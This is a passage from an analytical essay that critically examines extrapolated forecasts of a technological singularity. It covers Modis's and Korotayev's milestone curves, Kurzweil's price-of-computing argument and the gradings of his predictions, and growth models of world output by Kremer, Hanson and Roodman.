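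Twelve lists are still much better than one, and they dispel the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to fit a line. But they are weaker evidence against a bias that all the compilers share. Anyone who writes a short history of everything for human readers is likely to give the last few centuries more entries per year than the Cambrian.

### Modis's milestones and his two curves

Modis pooled the lists and got 302 events. He sorted them into a histogram with logarithmic time intervals, which are much wider in the distant past than near the present, and took its peaks as 28 "canonical" milestones. His sixth milestone, dated 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over about 200 million years. His last three milestones fall between 1900 and 1995. If he had grouped recent events as coarsely as those in the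 sixth milestone, a single milestone would cover everything from the first flowering plants to the internet.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) uses the milestones to measure complexity, which he defines as the capacity of a system to incorporate information at a given time. Informally, it is how hard the system is to describe. In his example, cream resting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the swirls in between are not. He defines entropy, S, as the system's total information content, and complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, C = dS/dt. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity rises to a peak and then falls.

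No measurement of information goes into his numbers. Modis assumes that a milestone's importance, I, equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the wait until the next milestone. He also assumes that all the milestones are about equally important. This gives

ΔC = I/ΔT,

where ΔC is the added complexity and ΔT is the wait. In his units I is 1, so a milestone followed by a wait of 45 years adds 1/45, or about 0.022. Complexity here is therefore another name for the frequency of milestones. The assumption of equal importance gives the first orangutans the same weight as the printing press. A milestone also receives a value only after the next one has arrived, which is why 28 milestones yield 27 values.

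Modis fitted two curves to these values, using the milestone's number instead of the calendar year as the time variable. One is an exponential. The other is the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of growth along an S-curve. Both fit most of the data about equally well. By turning the extrapolated values back into waits, he obtained dates for the next five milestones:

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
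|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential has a date of infinity because it grows exponentially with the milestone number, not with time. Each value is about 2.1 times the one before, so each wait is about 2.1 times shorter, and the waits add up to a finite period, as Solomonoff's doublings do. Modis calculated that by 2022 this curve would require a new milestone every six days. He acknowledged that the date of infinity could easily be wrong by more than twenty years.

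By his count, the exponential had predicted five milestones by 2024, and none had occurred. That count depended on his own judgment, and someone else might have included one or two, such as smartphones or gene editing. But nobody could have found a milestone every six days in 2022, so the exponential fit has failed as a forecast.

The exponential's failure doesn't establish the logistic, since many other curves also bend away from the exponential. The logistic fits the data better mainly because of the last point. After the milestone of about 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy), the exponential implies a wait of about 29 years. Modis has a wait of 45 years, because his next milestone is the internet and the human genome in 1995. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer in between, fourteen years before the web. If Modis had counted it as a milestone of about 1976, the wait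 would have been about 26 years, and the last point would have favoured the exponential.

### Two lists and two hyperbolas

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed the same milestones as a function of calendar time. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social and economic growth at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, divided one by each wait to get a rate in milestones per year. A hyperbola fits the rates best:

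rate = 2.054/(2029 − t).

This gives about one milestone per century around 1829, two centuries before the singularity, and one per millennium around the year 29. Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential and for overlooking that Kurzweil's own data indicate a mathematical singularity in 2029.

He then applied the method to a list of twenty turning points that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled without knowing of Modis's work. The two men shared no sources, since Modis used Western works in English and 27 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works or Russian translations. Their choices differ considerably, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Panov's list still gives almost the same equation, 1.886/(2027 − t), and R² is 0.999 for both lists. Korotayev concludes that a real and rigorous regularity has governed evolution on Earth for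 billions of years.

This is the best evidence that the line reflects more than a single compiler's taste. But the high R² adds little to it, because the waits range from 45 years to 6 billion, and over such a range an error by a factor of 1.5 barely lowers R². Refitting Modis's published dates with the singularity moved to 2000 or 2100 still gives an R² above 0.998. For an event more than 10,000 years old, moving the singularity by a century changes the time between the two by less than 1%. Only the last seven waits, all within the past 5,000 years, can therefore help much in estimating the date.

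Other analyses of this material date the singularity differently. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, a set of talk slides by Korotayev (2017), shows a "Panov–Diakonov singularity" in 2004, with a factor of 2.67, apparently the ratio between one phase and the next. Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and call a reliable date almost impossible to estimate. Their appendix accidentally illustrates one reason by giving Modis's ages as years before 2020, although he counted from 2000. Taken literally, this moves the internet from 1995 to 2015 and any fitted singularity twenty years later, but a chart of the ages would look exactly the same.

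Korotayev also points out that his dates are close to 2026.87, when von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity. Bellina and colleagues think it is a mistake to attribute both patterns to one process. The hyperbola in the population data describes the number of people, while the one in the milestone data describes the rate at which new milestones appear. Bellina and colleagues can derive the milestone pattern by assuming that new milestones arise from combinations of any number of earlier ones, but population growth requires only pairs.

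If Korotayev's formula for Modis's list held without a break, milestones would have followed the internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029. Korotayev thinks it more likely that the singularity marks a turning point, after which the pace of global evolution will slow. That may happen, but a curve that rises to infinity does not imply it. Bellina and colleagues, whose models also lack a limiting factor, say that such models therefore cannot predict a slowdown.

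### Acceleration or memory

When two compilers disagree about the events but get the same curve, the curve may reflect a law of history or a shared way of remembering it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, raises the second possibility about his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He observes that the intervals between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seem to converge to zero within the next few decades, but asks whether this impression is only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

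A simple example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that something important has happened every ten years for the last 40,000 years, with no acceleration, but historians remember only one event from 40,000 years ago, one from 20,000, one from 10,000, and so on. The wait after each remembered event is then half that event's age. On Kurzweil's axes the dots form a perfectly straight line, and the apparent rate of events is 2 divided by the time before the present. In Korotayev's fits, the corresponding numbers are 2.05 and 1.89.

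Modis concedes in an afterthought to his own paper that his milestones could follow an exponential pattern simply because recent events are familiar and old ones fade from memory. An acquaintance had told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years.

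Shortening the list does not show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory. If Modis's milestones stop at 1900, the best-fitting hyperbola still puts the singularity at about 2028, give or take some 45 years. This apparently successful hindcast could still come from memory, because Modis compiled the list around 2000. If memory shaped his choices, even the older entries would converge on about that year, which is well within the error range. A fair test needs lists that people wrote long ago. If compilers in 1800 and 1900 chose events that converge on their own time, Kelly is right about Franklin and the singularity moves with the observer. If their lists point to the twenty-first century, the acceleration is probably real.

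Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because fossils and dated rocks show that life remained single-celled for billions of years. Few people doubt that technology changed faster in the twentieth century than in the tenth. The claim that one smooth law connects these facts is much harder to defend, and a date for the singularity derived from that law is harder still.

### How Modis's own forecasts have done

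An S-curve is also an extrapolation, and Modis used several to argue that growth would soon level off. His best result came in the late 1980s, when some forecasts for AIDS were catastrophic. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all US deaths. He reports that the figures for the following decade confirmed this, before new drugs brought the number down.

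His energy forecast did worse. A 1988 chart projected that natural gas would progressively replace oil, but twenty years later he found that coal had kept its share at the expense of gas. The choice of period affects S-curves as much as hyperbolas, as his two S-curves for world population show. The one fitted to 1900–2009 levels off at about 9 billion, and the one fitted to the last two thousand years at 1,750 billion. He says the second figure is very uncertain, with an error of up to 75%, but even the bottom of that range is nearly fifty times the first figure.

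The forecasts he made against Kurzweil have mostly failed:

- **Moore's law.** Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by a factor of less than eight after 2012 and to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, which puts the ceiling below about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion. His series covers only Intel's processors, so the comparison is rough, but it implies a doubling about every two years, with no sign of the plateau.
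- **US output.** He wrote that growth would progressively slow from 2013 onward. According to official figures, real output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2023, compared with less than 2% in the decade before, which included a deep recession. His S-curve had fitted the earlier data much better than an exponential did, with a chi-square of 1,112 instead of 3,250.
- **Internet users.** Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected the share of people online to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, with a new wave of growth only later. By the early 2020s well over half of the people there were online.
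- **Windows.** He put Windows XP, which lasted about five years before its successor, at the midpoint of the system's history and expected later versions to have shorter lives. Windows 10 lasted six.

Modis had good reasons to expect ceilings, but in most of these cases he placed them too low or too early. These errors do not support the exponential fit or make a singularity more likely.

Modis's largest forecast, which is still open, is that the next milestone will come around 2033. He suggests it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars. He has not given a rule for deciding whether such a cluster counts as a milestone or what year to assign it. The year matters because his logistic fit puts the next milestone 38 years after 1995, while his exponential fit puts it 14 years after. If historians date an AI milestone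 to about 2022, the wait will have been 27 years, almost halfway between the two.

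## Kurzweil's forecast from the price of computing

Kurzweil bases his two best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, mainly on the falling price of computing. According to the NZ Herald, he has cited a single diagonal line, showing 85 years of growth in the computing power that a dollar buys, as the reason the singularity is only 20 years away. This index is easier to check than a list of milestones, because anyone can look up what a computer cost and how fast it ran. But to get from a price to a date, Kurzweil also needs an estimate of the brain's computing power and a reason to think that machines with that much power will be intelligent.

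### From 49 machines to a formula

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per 1,000 inflation-adjusted dollars of 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines used in early US censuses to the personal computer. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

He explains this record with his "law", which holds that people use each generation of tools to design the next and that success attracts more money. He accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve but says that a new one replaces it as it nears its limit, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

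*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the mathematics. V is computing power per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, as c₃e^(c₄t), so that

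dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

The growth rate of W now rises exponentially, which makes the growth double exponential.

Kurzweil chose double exponential growth over hyperbolic growth because it matches past trends and because he finds it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy are apparently finite. Finite resources would eventually stop a double exponential too. His model also depends on exponential growth in spending on computers, which can't exceed the size of the whole economy.

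The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data gives S, the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys in a given year:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900, 2.5 billion a second in 2000 and 10^16 a second in 2023, with no error range. The chart's index also changes in 2000, because Kurzweil assumed that from then on computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his reckoning, a factor of 100 corresponds to about six years.

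Critics have asked how anyone can predict technology when nobody can predict a single project. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, compares the problem to a gas, whose pressure is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. The comparison shows that a whole can be predictable even when its parts are not. But physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, while nobody has derived the price of computing from the behaviour of engineers and investors.

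### What happened to prices after 2005

Kurzweil wrote in his 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. The formula implies a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, so the actual increase was about a twentieth of the predicted one. He nevertheless concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

Kurzweil also now describes the record as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth with a constant doubling time, about sixteen months. Under the formula, the doubling time should have shrunk from about fourteen months in 2005 to eleven in 2023. Computing became cheaper very quickly, which many sceptics did not expect, but his figures no longer show the acceleration for which he named the law of accelerating returns.

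People can check several of his other 2005 forecasts before 2029. The forecasts in the table come from his question-and-answer essay and the similar list in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine.

| Year | What Kurzweil expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Supercomputers reach 10^16 calculations per second | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| 2020 | 1,000 dollars buys 10^16 calculations per second | Not yet |
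| Mid-2020s | Effective models of the whole human brain | Not yet |
| End of the 2020s | Machines match the range and subtlety of human intelligence | Open |
| 2030 | 1,000 dollars buys a thousand times the power of a brain | Open, but far behind |
| 2045 | Technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow | Open |

How far the price forecast missed depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in 2025 at a list price of 1,999 dollars, performs about 105 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second. Per 1,000 dollars, that is about 1/200 of what Kurzweil forecast. He was right that AI would use cheaper kinds of calculation, but even in the coarser 8-bit arithmetic that suits neural networks, where the card is about eight times faster, it falls short by a factor of about 25.

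### Three estimates of the brain

To turn the price curve into a date for brain-equivalent hardware, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which he later rounded to 10^16. He considers this enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. He estimated that simulating every connection in detail would take about 10^19 calculations per second.

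The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina instead. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he compared it with robot vision programs, which need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction and a calculation are not quite the same unit, but the difference is small compared with the gap between these estimates.

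The following table shows when 1,000 dollars would buy each amount of computing. The first column of dates follows Kurzweil's formula. The second starts from the formula's level in 2005 and uses the sixteen-month doubling time he now reports.

| Estimate of the brain (calculations per second) | Formula | Doubling every sixteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2017 | 2020 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil, by function) | 2023 | 2029 |
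| 10^19 (Kurzweil, in detail) | 2032 | 2042 |

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even an error of several powers of ten in estimating the brain's computing capacity would move his dates by only "a relatively small number of years". The highest estimate is 100,000 times the lowest, a gap of 16.6 doublings, which would take 22 years at sixteen months each. That is a small shift for so large a factor, but in 2005 the year 2029 was only 24 years away, so uncertainty about the brain could move the date by almost the full length of the forecast.

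Changing the assumed trend can also move the date, even if the brain estimate stays the same. Grace (2015) reports that by 2009 Moravec thought computers needed another 20 to 30 years, seemingly because he believed cost reductions had slowed since 1990. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with his earlier projection.

### How 2029 becomes 2045

Kurzweil's later date needs a much higher threshold than a single brain. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), researchers who study AI forecasts reconstructed his argument from the book:

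1. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines will perform about 10^35 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10^26.
4. A single year's new machines will therefore have a billion times the power of all human brains.
5. A change this large amounts to a singularity.

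The weak point is the last step, where Kurzweil requires a year's new machines to have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. On his numbers, they match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he does not consider that a profound enough change. AI Impacts found it unclear why a billionfold advantage would transform society if equality would not. Had he required a factor of a million, the date would have come ten doublings earlier, or about thirteen years at the present rate.

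His own descriptions of 2045 vary by about that much. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his ideas, quotes him as saying that by then people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. In his 2024 book, he keeps the date but predicts a millions-fold increase.

The hardware figures are not very consistent either. In the book's argument, 1,000 dollars buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 in the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. The formula in the appendix reaches 10^26 in 2049. Starting from the formula's 2005 level and doubling every sixteen months, the figure would reach 10^26 in about 2073.

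In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the singularity should come so long after human-level AI. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), a collection of his talks, he answered that superhuman machines in the 2030s would be remarkable but would still seem separate from people, whereas the singularity requires people to have merged with AI. He expected exponential progress rather than a sudden intelligence explosion. The sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity therefore depend on progress in brain implants and medical nanorobots, which the price of computing does not measure.

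### Software and the "complexity brake"

Cheaper computing makes more AI research possible, but it does not show how much intelligence that research will produce. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2011, a supercomputer reached his estimate of the brain's computing power, but it could do nothing like what a person does.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse engineering the human brain, which he says in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* that scientists will have finished by 2029. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year, and that researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. AI Impacts objects that he never translated this progress into years, so his evidence doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

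Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the same step in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They argued that understanding of the brain does not grow exponentially, because each discovery reveals more detail to explain. Researchers then need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would slow AI software as well as neuroscience.

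Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design must be simpler than it appears. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. He argued that this is too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year with knowledge gained from reading documents.

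The genome argument puts a valid limit on the length of the instructions, but not on the work of understanding them. A few lines of computer code can behave in ways that take mathematicians decades to explain, and a genome also needs a living cell to carry out its instructions. Progress in neuroscience has been closer to what Allen and Greaves expected. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

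But engineers advanced AI without waiting for neuroscience, by training large neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous quantities of text and other data. Kurzweil had also expected something like this. In 2001 he forecast that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. His date was a few years too early, but this forecast describes the origin of today's language models much better than his forecasts about brain scanning do.

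### Inventions in daily life

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann denies that technology as a whole has sped up. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compares his own life since 1956 with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and computers. He saw computers become much more powerful, but few other changes as large. He adds that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime.

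Both lists depend on what their author considers important, as Kurzweil's milestones did. One reader answered Nordmann with dozens of later inventions, from pacemakers to the internet. The mortality figure is better evidence, but whether it shows that medical progress slowed depends on whether one counts lives or percentages. In West Germany in the mid-1950s, about 4 babies in every 100 died in their first year, and fifty years later about 4 in every 1,000 did in Germany. That fall of about 90% saved fewer lives than the earlier fall, because fewer babies were dying to begin with.

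Nordmann is more convincing when he warns against applying Moore's law to other fields, which he calls extrapolating an extrapolation. Computers can analyse a drop of blood faster every year, but doctors cannot use the extra measurements until they understand the diseases behind them. His example of brain–computer interfaces has held up less well. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and he ridiculed the idea that they might match the speed of speech by 2020, arguing that sending each bit takes too much concentration. The projection was too early, but in 2023 two research teams reported implants that overcame this obstacle and let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation.

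### More computing, smaller gains

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvements in hardware don't translate into equal improvements in intelligence. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his working paper, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, and the prediction of weather and oil reserves. The number of transistors in a circuit rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also argues that ideas become harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

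One reply is that steady gains in chess ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's point but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points each time its computing power doubles. A millionfold increase in computing, or about twenty doublings, would add 1,000 points and multiply its odds against any given opponent by about 316. Even measured by odds, performance would grow much more slowly than computing.

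These modest returns matter less for the 2029 forecast than for the 2045 one. If the same program needs another 500 points to equal the world champion, ten doublings of computing are enough, which at sixteen months each take just over thirteen years. Linear gains can therefore take a machine past human level at a definite date. But the 2045 forecast requires that a million times as much computing make people or machines a million times more intelligent, and linear gains don't support that inference.

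A commenter on the forum post gives another reply, which doesn't require measuring intelligence. If investment makes AI research labour cheap quickly enough, the total amount of effective research can accelerate even though each improvement is harder than the last. Thorstad's examples of diminishing returns don't rule this out, because the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Thorstad responds that the acceleration must also last. World population growth accelerated for a while after 1800, and the results were impressive, but it didn't cause the kind of break in history that the singularity hypothesis predicts.

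The chess, weather and drug figures support Thorstad's position. He also challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that had improved exponentially for a long time, and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is now a candidate. Both sides accept that the price of computing fell exponentially, so it can't settle the disagreement.

### Three gradings of Kurzweil's predictions

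Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his method. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, counting 78% as entirely correct, 8% as "essentially correct", 12% as partially correct and 2% as wrong. The first two categories add up to the 86% success rate that his supporters often quote. "Essentially correct" included predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two.

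In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements, and nine volunteers from the online forum LessWrong rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. About 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true". In 2020 he repeated the exercise with a larger group and 105 statements about 2019. This time about 24% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and just over half were plainly "false".

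The first two gradings cover the same year, so the difference between 86% and 42% comes from the graders and their rules. Kurzweil gave himself credit for late arrivals and often for technologies that existed but few people used. For example, his prediction that people would create most text by speaking to computers looks better if graders consider whether good speech recognition existed than if they consider how people wrote. The volunteers had no reputation at stake, and LessWrong's readers are generally sympathetic to the idea of transformative AI, so hostility is unlikely to explain their lower marks.

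The scores probably dropped further for 2019 because the predictions looked further ahead and depended more on what people would choose to use. Kurzweil wrote that by then keyboards would be rare, people would seldom use paper books, and displays in glasses and contact lenses would be routine. Cheap computing makes such products possible, but customers decide whether to adopt them. None of the gradings compares Kurzweil with another informed person answering the same questions, so even the highest score would not establish that the law of accelerating returns produced his successes.

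### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI once seemed extreme. He recalls that at a 2000 Stanford conference on his forecast, about 80% of the experts agreed that such machines would come but thought it would take a hundred years. His 2024 book cites a 2018 survey in which experts still didn't expect them until around 2060. According to Kurzweil, Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said in October 2014 that machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google presented a system that could do so.

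Forecasters have since moved towards his date. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the consensus reached 2029 in May 2022 and for a time was as early as 2026. His date falls between two forecasts listed there in July 2026: August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has to meet stricter conditions.

Whether Kurzweil is right depends on which version of his forecast one uses. In the version he has repeated since 1999, a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges hold written conversations and try to tell a computer from a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a character. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which runs until the end of 2029,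 has much stricter rules. Each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours, and the machine must convince at least two of them that it is human.

In the 2024 conversation with Diamandis, Kurzweil set a higher standard, saying that AI would equal or beat any human at "every single thing that humans can do". By late 2026, leading systems outperform most specialists on many difficult written problems in mathematics and programming. But people still have to direct and check these systems' work on long projects, and robots remain far behind people at ordinary physical work. Current systems could pass a short conversational test, but meeting the higher standard would require a great deal of progress in three years.

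Even so, 2029 looks much more plausible than most critics allowed in 2005. If human-level AI arrives by then, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but his reasons for it have held up less well. Computing is about twenty times more expensive than his formula implied, and the whole-brain models he expected by the mid-2020s do not exist. AI companies made up for the slower fall in prices by spending far more on each system and finding better ways to train it. His book mentions a 2023 Google cloud machine that performed about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, more than the highest of the three brain estimates. It cost far more than 1,000 dollars, and nothing in the price curve indicated that companies would pay for it.

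## Forecasts from world economic output

World output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, is a broader index than the price of a calculation because it includes what people produce with computers. Machines that transformed the economy would have to affect it. Its growth has also accelerated. The earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years, while the latest took 19, from 2000 to 2019. Some economists with no interest in lists of milestones therefore take further acceleration seriously.

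### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer combined this with Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per head is back at subsistence, so better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher income per head.

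With the amount of land fixed, output is AN^α, where A is technology, N is population and α is a number below 1 that reflects the crowding of the land. Income per head is AN^(α − 1). For it to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Technology itself grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person, so

dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α).

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost exactly the law that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, but Kremer derived it from a mechanism. In his data, annual population growth rises from about 0.0003% a million years ago to 0.06% in the year 1, 0.6% around 1800 and 2% in the 1960s.

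He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and so could not share inventions. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world curve, but there were only a handful of such societies, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

The simple model does not account for the slowdown since the 1960s. In Kremer's fuller version, population responds to income with a delay, so people slowly become richer, and at high incomes they have fewer children. His model explains past growth but does not predict a date for a singularity.

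Davidson (2021) uses the same mechanism in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* to ask whether growth could exceed 30% a year before 2100. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. Davidson's explanation is that extra output used to produce more people as well as more capital and technology, and that falling birth rates broke this loop. AI that could do people's work would restore the loop, because output can buy more machines. This argument depends on what AI will be able to do, which cannot be extrapolated from past output.

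### Different curves through one history

Forecasters who extrapolate from the historical record have to choose a curve. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) chose power laws that become infinite at a finite date. They fitted these to population and output since the year 0 and to share prices, with American prices starting in 1790. For output they tried singularities in 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found the fit satisfactory each time. When they estimated the date from the data instead, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones share index and 2067 for the S&P index. They called such dates "still not very reliable". They then added waves that shorten as the singularity approaches, and got 2052, give or take ten years. The waves may be real, but they also make the curve more flexible and so easier to fit to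 the data.

Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as an abrupt change of regime, like water freezing. They suggest that the change may already have begun, because population growth peaked around 1970. This makes their forecast for 2052 hard to test, but their simpler share-price curves can be checked now. Their S&P curve gives about 1,300 for 2000, close to the real figure, and several hundred thousand for 2026. The index began 2026 at about 7,000. Part of the curve's upward bend came from inflation, which was much higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. They tried subtracting a constant 4% a year, but that leaves the bend in place.

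Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, rejected the single accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) treats history as a series of periods of ordinary exponential growth. In one version, output doubled every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, with a transitional term in between. The sum of these four exponentials misses the data by 1.8% on average. The best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. The exponentials have some advantage in this comparison because they have eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three.

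A sum of exponentials never becomes infinite. To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble one of the earlier ones. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did, it ends in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which mode he uses, and the economy then doubles every 18 days to four years. In the version he preferred, where modes can blend into each other, the new doubling time is about two weeks, but the dates are 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote. His summary of the new doubling time also changed as he revised the work, from "between one month and four years" in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) to weeks in May 2000 and days in the December revision. He called the evidence weak, as it must be with a sample of only three or four jumps.

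The preferred version can be tested against the years since. It gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years and has the world economy still speeding up towards that rate. Growth should therefore have risen from about 5% a year in 2000 to 5.5% in 2020, and output should have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products, and applying the same allowance raises the actual increase to about 2.3-fold. The plain sum of exponentials implies a 2.4-fold increase, which is much closer.

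Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to the hyperbola and added chance. David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that

growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock,

where Y is output, s and B are constants and δ is a slow loss through depreciation. An epidemic or a lucky invention can then change everything that follows, so the model gives a probability for each date. Fitted to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B is 0.55, which corresponds to p = 1.55. Each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The median date of infinity is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

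Roodman doesn't believe that last number, since he calls the model substantially incomplete. He takes the result as a sign of instability, meaning that output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. When he let production use up natural resources in a simulation, the explosion turned into a crash. He argues that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input grows at a fixed rate. If people, capital, skills and technology all depend on output, growth either accelerates or fails. Ord notes a limit to such reasoning. If the law must be a power of A, exponential growth looks like an improbable special case because p has to be exactly 1, but that conclusion depends mostly on the assumed form of the law.

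The model fits most of history well, with most observations between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what it predicted. Since 1960, however, each observation has fallen lower in its predicted range than the one before. On a hyperbola, leaving out the shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate). Reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual figure. With 2025's growth of a little over 3%, the same B puts infinity in the early 2080s. If growth stays at 3%, the predicted date will always be about 60 years away. Roodman's own estimate has already receded in a similar way. His median was 2031 with data up to 2000, which was 31 years ahead, and 2047 with data up to 2019, which was still 28 years ahead.

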